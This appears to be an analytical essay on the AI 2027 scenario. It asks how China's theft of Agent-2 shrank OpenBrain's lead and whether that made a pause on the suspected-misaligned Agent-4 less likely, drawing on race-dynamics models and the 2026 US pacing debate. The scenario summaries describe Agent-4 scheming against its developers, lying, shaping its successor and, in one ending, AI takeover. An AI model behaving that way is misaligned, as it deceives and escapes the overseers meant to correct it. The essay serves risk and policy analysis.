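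The evidence against DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and most of the 12 came out later. Claude 3.7, for instance, appeared in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so some of the later American ones could have contributed to the updates, but the list can't show how much of R1's original success came from distillation.

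Distillation is cheap. Even at ten times RAND's estimate of the cost of running a model, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, a twentieth of the budget RAND gives for a standard state hacking operation. The likely penalties are also milder, such as closed accounts, lawsuits and perhaps sanctions, whereas the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027 leads to cyberattacks and military moves around Taiwan.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

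Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. A second index gives a similar figure. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched an American closed model within 93 days on the Progress Index. It was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, another combined score.

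The gap looks wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or similar ones, so the private figure is probably a better guide to new kinds of work.

| Measure | How far behind |
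|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months behind one American model |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Opinions vary even more. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote after Kimi K3's release in July that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. That month Schneider estimated the gap at five or six months, down from 9 to 12 two months earlier. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls, a maturing chip industry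 and a crackdown on distillation.

Results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 support both answers. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it scored 1543 to Claude Fable 5's 1574 on a private test of office work with thousands of input files. The scores work like chess ratings, so Fable 5 would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons. In a joint British and American government evaluation of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent while the top American models averaged 76.2, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw and has to build a working attack on it.

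Distillation could explain part of this contrast. American companies sell help with office work to anyone who pays, but they train their models to refuse many requests to attack computer systems, so a rival can't collect many good answers to such requests. Moonshot may also have cared less about hacking.

The scenario's six-month gap fits this evidence well. DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain's best model, released or not, while the public indexes cover only models that outsiders can test. If American labs keep a model to themselves for two months on average, a four-month gap on those indexes means a real gap of six months.

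### Twenty companies instead of one project

Beijing has shown no sign of merging its AI companies into the single project that the scenario begins in mid-2026. In the scenario, the group led by DeepCent has almost half of China's AI computing power by now and nearly all of it by August 2027. Schneider counted 15 to 20 Chinese companies building their own models in July 2026, including a food delivery company. Investors and large technology companies inside China pay for most of the work.

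Schneider described the Chinese government's attitude from 2018 to 2025 as "benign neglect", with officials mainly worried about what the models might say about Tiananmen. In 2026 the Politburo held a study session on artificial general intelligence. In July President Xi Jinping told an AI conference that openness was good for humanity and for China's place in the world. That position is close to the opposite of the approach in AI 2027, where DeepCent has a walled-off site at Tianwan.

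Xi also left himself room to change course, according to Schneider. He called for AI to be safe and controllable, and quoted from a debate in 81 BC about whether the state should take over the salt industry. Schneider pointed out that nobody reading the White House's emails in March 2026 would have guessed how fast it would turn to restricting AI after Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April. A Chinese model with similar hacking skills could alarm Beijing in the same way. So a merger in 2027 is possible, but it would start from a much lower base. Dean estimated that in late 2024 only about a fifth of the computing power China used went into developing advanced AI.

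If Chinese intelligence stole Agent-2 today, it would have to choose which companies to give it to, and those companies compete with each other, publish their models and have foreign customers. Giving it to one company would use only a small part of China's chips. Giving it to ten would make it more likely that somebody would talk, or release a model that bore traces of the original. China could also force the merger that the scenario assumes has already happened, but that would take months, and the stolen model would lose value in the meantime.

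### What only the weights would give

To distil a rival's model, a lab has to be able to query it. OpenBrain sells Agent-1 in 2026, so DeepCent could distil it all year, but it still ends the year six months behind. OpenBrain never sells Agent-2, so the next model DeepCent could distil is Agent-3-mini, released in July 2027, five months after the theft. Real companies have also begun to hold back models, as Anthropic did with the strongest version of Mythos Preview.

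The scenario leaves out a middle option, stealing Agent-2's output instead of its weights. Three datacenters full of Agent-2 copies spend March 2027 writing training data for OpenBrain's next models, and an insider could copy some of that text out. A billion tokens of it is about 4 gigabytes, 2,500 times smaller than a 10-terabyte weights file. At the upload rate OpenBrain allows after the theft, the weights would take three months to copy out and the text less than an hour. This would be distillation from an unreleased model, by a spy instead of a customer, and it would be much harder to notice than a transfer from 25 servers at once.

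But DeepCent would still have to train a model on the data, and it would get an imitation of uncertain quality. With the weights, it could run as many copies of Agent-2 itself as its chips allowed, and OpenBrain's tests had already established the model's abilities. Automated research needs models that can work for a long time on unsolved problems, and a question-and-answer collection probably covers those badly. The wider gap on private benchmarks is further evidence of this.

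Stealing a model is therefore worth the risk to Beijing mainly when an American lab won't sell it, it greatly speeds up AI research, and China has enough chips in one place to use it. China also has to be several months behind, or the copy will be out of date before it is useful. In the scenario, all of this is true in February 2027. In late 2026, China is about that far behind and labs have started to hold models back, but Chinese chips are spread over many companies, and Beijing doesn't seem to believe yet that a few months' lead could decide anything. A theft that Washington was sure to notice doesn't look worth the risk to Beijing now.

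American policy could change that. The agencies advise AI companies to detect distillers and quietly worsen the answers they receive. If this works, Chinese models will fall further behind, perhaps to the nine months Ahmed mentions, and a stolen model will become more valuable as the gap grows. The advice is still sensible because it slows a rival down and takes little effort, but companies that follow it should expect more attention from spies.

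An intelligence service might also want the weights for hacking, a use for which the chip shortage would hardly matter. A 10-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 125 H100s, and each group of that size can serve many requests at once, so a few thousand chips would support a large number of attacks. Hacking is also where Kimi K3 was furthest behind. China wouldn't need a national project or a theory about superintelligence for this, only a way to take the weights undetected, and it would have good reason to keep the theft secret so that it could steal the next model too.

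## Does the theft make misalignment warnings harder to act on?

The theft of Agent-2 makes the later warning about Agent-4 harder to act on by cutting OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent from six months to two. When OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, that narrow lead becomes one of the main arguments against pausing it. *AI 2027* also connects the theft to cyberattacks, the removal of safety-minded staff, a failed treaty and the decision to put Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Most of these would probably have happened anyway, if a little later.

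### From the theft to the vote on Agent-4

The cyberattacks on DeepCent and the military moves around Taiwan depend most directly on the theft, because without it the President would have had nothing to retaliate for in February 2027. But tension between the US and China predates the theft. In mid-2026 Chinese officials are already discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to undo the West's advantage in chips, and Dean expected both countries to sabotage each other's AI research a little that year. When hawks in Beijing call for action against Taiwan again in August 2027, their reason is that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, still supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips, which the theft did not change.

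The theft contributes less to the American government's focus on winning. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities at the February briefing, before the weights are stolen, because of what Agent-2 could do in cyberwarfare. By August AI has sped up OpenBrain's research so much that officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. They conclude that the country must keep building stronger AI or lose catastrophically to China. The speed-up would have alarmed them even without the theft, but the United States would then have held the six-month lead itself, and the fear of losing would have been much harder to justify.

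The security clearances have other causes too. The President was already adding security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract when the theft took place. When the clearances arrive in May, OpenBrain also shuts out people who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they will become whistleblowers. Whistleblowing is a different problem from spying, so the theft gave the company more of an opportunity than a reason to remove them. Removing them doesn't prevent a leak, since someone passes the safety team's memo to the *New York Times* in October.

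The theft's lasting damage is to leave fewer people to check Agent-4. When the memo circulates, OpenBrain has only about ten experienced alignment researchers with access to its best models. In the slowdown ending, it quickly vets several dozen more from outside and multiplies its expertise by five, which it could presumably have done in May.

China's approaches to American diplomats in August lead nowhere. American officials discuss a treaty and ask whether both countries could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue, but they prefer to extend their own lead. The theft is a good reason to doubt China's word, although the scenario doesn't give it as the reason. Without the theft, China would have been further behind and more eager for a deal, but the United States would have been further ahead and probably less eager.

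By September OpenBrain has also handed its cybersecurity to Agent-4. Some copies watch the network for suspicious traffic, others attack it to find weaknesses, and others repair what they find. OpenBrain chooses Agent-4 because it is a superhuman hacker and because the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme. The theft makes that risk vivid, but OpenBrain already lets its AIs do nearly everything else, so it would probably have chosen Agent-4 for its hacking skill alone. Any warning about Agent-4 is now harder to act on, because switching it off would also remove the company's best protection against another theft.

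In September the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would design a more transparent successor. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. After the leak in October, many members of Congress want to stop AI altogether, and European leaders hold summits with India, Israel, Russia and China to demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to decide what to do.

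Opponents of a pause make the same two points to the committee. They add that only strikes on Chinese datacenters or a last-minute treaty could protect the American lead, and that both are extreme and unlikely. Their dismissal of a treaty is odd, since China has just publicly joined the call for a pause, and its diplomats asked for talks two months earlier. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

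The scenario has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down. If it votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and by 2030 AIs have taken over and killed nearly everyone. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories and questions them separately. It catches them in contradictory lies, shuts the model down and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read.

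If two of the ten members change sides, the result flips. So if how close DeepCent was swayed two of them, the theft decided the vote. The other argument, that the evidence was inconclusive, doesn't depend on China.

### What two months are worth

OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August, so its two-month lead equals 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or a little over four years. At the pace of 2012 to 2023, that much progress would cut the computing power needed for a given result about 75-fold. By September the multiplier is 50, and two months equal more than eight years of ordinary progress.

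These figures help explain the committee's fear of losing the lead, but they don't mean that a two-month pause would give the safety team four years of research. Agent-3 can code up experiments quickly, but the researchers can't trust it to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. People have to make that judgement at their usual speed. The lead is therefore worth years for building stronger models, but closer to two months for checking whether a model is safe.

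A pause could also last somewhat longer than the lead. In August DeepCent's multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's was in June. If DeepCent then sped up as quickly as OpenBrain had, it would reach OpenBrain's August level in two months. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August, so if the rise was even, it did about 35 months' worth of ordinary research. That would take DeepCent three and a half months if its multiplier stayed at 10.

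The slowdown ending fits this estimate. The committee votes in October, and by December the two sides have models of similar ability. OpenBrain's first transparent and aligned model, Safer-2, arrives in January 2028, about three months after the vote. Because its lead is only two months, OpenBrain loses first place during the slowdown. With its six-month lead from before the theft, it could have finished the same work and still been about three months ahead. This is the clearest way the theft changes the outcome.

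Without the theft, OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent might not have stayed at six months. OpenBrain tightens its security because of the theft, and otherwise more spies would have kept their access and passed on more research secrets. But DeepCent has fewer chips, so it would have tended to fall further behind. Six months is a reasonable middle guess.

OpenBrain's position depends on its computing power as well as its lead. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five biggest trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028 OpenBrain's AIs multiply its pace of research by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's.

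The White House drew up this plan in August, so anyone on the committee who knows about it has reason to think the United States could lose the lead for a few months and win it back. But the plan works smoothly because the other companies' leaders agree to it in return for a role in the merged project. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also wrote this ending to show how people might stay in control from a bad starting point, so it is weak evidence that a slowdown would go this well.

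### Would OpenBrain have spent a longer lead on safety?

If OpenBrain would have raced ahead with any lead, it doesn't matter much that the theft shortened its lead. The scenario includes several decisions about whether to slow down or make a deal, made at points when the gap between US and Chinese AI capabilities differs.

| Date | DeepCent's position | What the Americans decide |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Two months behind | They don't take up China's approaches about a treaty |
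| October 2027 | Two months behind | The committee votes 6–4, for or against slowing down |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | The President turns down "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level | Talks produce nothing, and the US tightens export controls |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind | The President chooses to race and defeat China |

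The size of the American lead hardly seems to affect the decision to continue. When China is close, the Americans can't risk stopping. When China falls back to three months behind, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. In December, with the two sides level, neither wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the other to keep a bargain.

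OpenBrain's record on misalignment warnings isn't encouraging even before the theft has much effect. In April 2027, when DeepCent has had the stolen model running well for only a few weeks, OpenBrain's position is that its alignment methods seem to work and that anyone who disagrees has to prove it.

OpenBrain also faces pressure from American rivals. *AI 2027* puts them three to nine months behind, so a three-month slowdown would let the nearest one catch up. Even if DeepCent had been half a year behind, OpenBrain's managers could have cited these rivals as a reason not to slow down.

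But the government can order American companies to slow down together, as it effectively does in the slowdown ending, while it has no such power over DeepCent. Some of OpenBrain's American rivals ask for regulation in July, though they want it to slow only OpenBrain. So the theft gives the government a reason to race that domestic competition would not.

A longer lead alone would probably not have made OpenBrain cautious. But it would have removed one of the two arguments the leadership gave in September, when it was still interested in the safety team's proposal, and the committee was two votes away from a different decision. I expect a six-month lead would have made a slowdown noticeably more likely, though far from certain.

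### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a close race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

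A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners, since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The case closest to the scenario is the one where all teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better for the second team only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*.

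The highest safety level the leader can choose without the second team taking the gamble is Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. Averaged over all possible margins, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is smaller than *e*, with a longer formula for larger μ.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose μ/(*en*), or full safety if that reaches 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

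| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is always least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, which surprised its authors. Such a team has reason to be careful because it might win without taking risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks, but they rarely win. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often. At low enmity, knowing only one's own capability can be more dangerous than knowing everyone's, as the bottom row shows. With full enmity, μ = 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of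 disaster from 67 to 83 per cent.

### Putting the theft into the model

The theft reduces Δ, because the second team now has much of what the leader has. It probably also raises *e*, since cyberattacks and warships make each side's victory look worse to the other. Both changes lower Δ/*e*. The theft also spreads information: DeepCent learns exactly how good Agent-2 is, and OpenBrain knows what DeepCent has because OpenBrain built the model.

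Applying the model to leads measured in months requires an estimate of how long full safety takes. In the slowdown ending, it takes about three months, the time from the vote to Safer-2. If three months count as one unit, a six-month lead gives a Δ of 2, enough for full safety even at full enmity. A two-month lead gives a Δ of two-thirds, and at full enmity the leader would then accept a one-in-three chance of disaster. A domestic rival three months behind, with an enmity of 0.5, puts exactly as much pressure on OpenBrain as DeepCent did when it was six months behind, so before the theft neither would have forced OpenBrain to cut corners.

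These numbers are only an illustration, and the model probably overstates how much a longer lead would have helped. The leader in the model gains nothing from winning by more than it needs to, so it uses its whole lead for safety, whereas OpenBrain's leaders want to use their lead against China and get the next AI model sooner.

The teams also choose their precautions once, at the start, and receive no warnings later. The model therefore can't represent the vote on Agent-4, which is about how to respond to new evidence. The model doesn't explain the theft well either. When everything is public, the second team's expected payoff is Δ(1 − *e*)/*e*, so a smaller margin Δ makes it worse off, or leaves it at zero if enmity is full. In this model China should steal only if it expects to overtake OpenBrain. Stealing just enough to come a close second would lead OpenBrain to take fewer precautions,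 without benefiting China.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a newer argument for racing that doesn't depend on a finish line. It describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. If one country slows down to improve safety while the other races on, its security falls, so both keep alignment to a minimum. Opponents of a pause make a similar argument to the committee.

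But in that formula, a month's pause does the leader the same harm whether the rival is two months or two years behind, so stolen weights make the victim less secure without making a pause more harmful. "DeepCent is just two months behind" is a good argument against pausing only if there is some point at which the leader wins for good, as in the 2013 model. The formula also has no term for a disaster. It assumes that the danger from a rival is immediate and the danger from misalignment lies in the future, and by October 2027 the dispute is over the second assumption.

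*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). The risk of catastrophe depends on how far the more advanced firm is past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. When the hazard is low enough, both firms race forever. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing, but under some conditions a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

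In this game only the leading firm's capability adds to the risk, so if the leader pauses, the risk stops rising until the follower catches up. Agent-2's theft would shorten the time the follower needs to catch up from about six months to two or three. This game seems to me to describe the harm from the theft better than the 2013 model does, because the leader can respond when the danger turns out to be greater than it expected.

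The newer work reaches a different conclusion about information than the 2013 paper. Fudenberg and Koh's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) studies such a game and finds that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results probably differ because of the number of choices each side makes. In a single choice, knowing that a rival is close makes a team reckless. Over many choices, a firm that has agreed to go slowly needs to see that the other is doing the same. China already has much of its computing power in an isolated site when the theft happens, and OpenBrain closes most of its outside connections afterwards. These measures protect each side from spies but also make it harder for the other to check.

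*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the harm that a disaster does to everyone else, and the contest for first place. A theft mainly affects the contest. A lab that is impatient, or ignores the harm to others, will race even without competition from China.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simple game in which two players each either always develop safely or always cut corners. If the maximum risk of disaster from cutting corners is below about 52 per cent, both players cut corners. Between 52 and 92 per cent, either both do or neither does. Above 92 per cent, the only stable result is that both develop safely. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but in that game an inconclusive warning that raised the committee's estimate of the danger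 from 10 to 30 per cent would change nothing.

The Chinese side faces a danger too. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The Party orders the company to adopt a quick alignment method that everyone present hopes will work. Without the theft, DeepCent would have been further behind and under even more pressure to accept such a fix.

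### Does the story teach the wrong lesson?

Some readers object that *AI 2027* is effectively a story about beating China. The race drives most of the plot, China steals the model, and only an American AI turns out to be aligned. Safety and American victory are therefore the same outcome in the story, and a politician who reads it quickly will remember the victory more than the safety.

There is some evidence that it does. In a 2025 interview, Ross Douthat asked Vice-President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause too, leaving Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

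Vance didn't need the scenario to think this, because Washington had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for about a decade. He also didn't rule out a pause. Many readers will remember the lesson that the objection describes, but the plot doesn't support it. In the race ending, the United States stays ahead of China until the end, and everybody loses. The Chinese AI is misaligned too, and it makes a deal with the American one at the expense of both countries.

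Kokotajlo and his co-authors reply that *AI 2027* is a prediction, "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They think slowing down is the better choice at the branching point but reject many of the other choices in both endings. Kokotajlo has described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, and said the team was working on a branch with a competent government.

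This answers the charge that they want a race, but a forecast can still encourage one. If officials come to expect that China will steal the best model and never agree to a pause, they have less reason to offer China a deal, and the forecast becomes more likely to come true.

Another objection is that the proposed remedy, better lab security, makes the race a little fiercer with each improvement. If anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one because nobody would gain much by it. But if theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very powerful AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race.

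In terms of the 2013 model, easy theft reduces the leader's margin but also lowers enmity, because a loser who can copy the winner's AI hasn't lost much. Safety depends on the ratio of the two, so the argument could be right in principle, but it doesn't fit the facts well. Investors have put tens of billions of dollars into labs that a capable state could probably steal from, presumably because the labs earn their money from customers, and a copy held by Chinese intelligence takes few of them away. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 doesn't make OpenBrain race any less.

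Weak security also lets people with worse intentions than a rival lab get hold of models. In July 2027 outside evaluators retrain Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons, and the government concludes that terrorists with its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. That risk alone justifies protecting the weights. The argument about racing is a reason to pair that protection with an agreement that gives whoever holds a secure lead some obligation to use it carefully.

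### The debate about pacing in 2026

In the real world, the argument about slowing down AI development began before anyone had reported a theft like Agent-2's. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyses that proposal.

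President Trump took a different approach when he met AI leaders at the White House on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In the scenario, by contrast, the Oversight Committee includes government officials and can stop the use of a model.

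In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for laws instead. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He doesn't support a general pause.

A fixed wait would have given OpenBrain's safety team two or three months to study Agent-4 before it began designing Agent-5. The team wouldn't have needed to prove that the model was misaligned or win a vote on circumstantial evidence.

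The wait would also have used up OpenBrain's two-month lead. A lab with a six-month lead, which is roughly what American labs seem to have now, could absorb one wait, but not two or three in a row if Chinese companies kept going and the waiting labs made no other progress. A theft would make the proposal much harder to defend, even though the danger would be the same.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing the labs of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, a different complaint from Vance's worry about China. The China argument was available throughout, and it may have mattered more in private than in public. But the best-known public answer to Amodei was about the companies' motives, and Basu's summary of the September terms doesn't mention a rival.

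So Washington declined to slow the labs down in 2026, even though no theft was known. This suggests that the theft in the scenario strengthens a choice the government was already inclined to make. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody in 2026 had evidence about a model as worrying as OpenBrain's evidence about Agent-4. If China were caught stealing a leading model during this debate, Sacks's side would have a far stronger argument than regulatory capture. The theft would do the most damage to the proposal in the employees' letter, since an international effort to pace AI needs American officials to be willing to believe that China will do its part.
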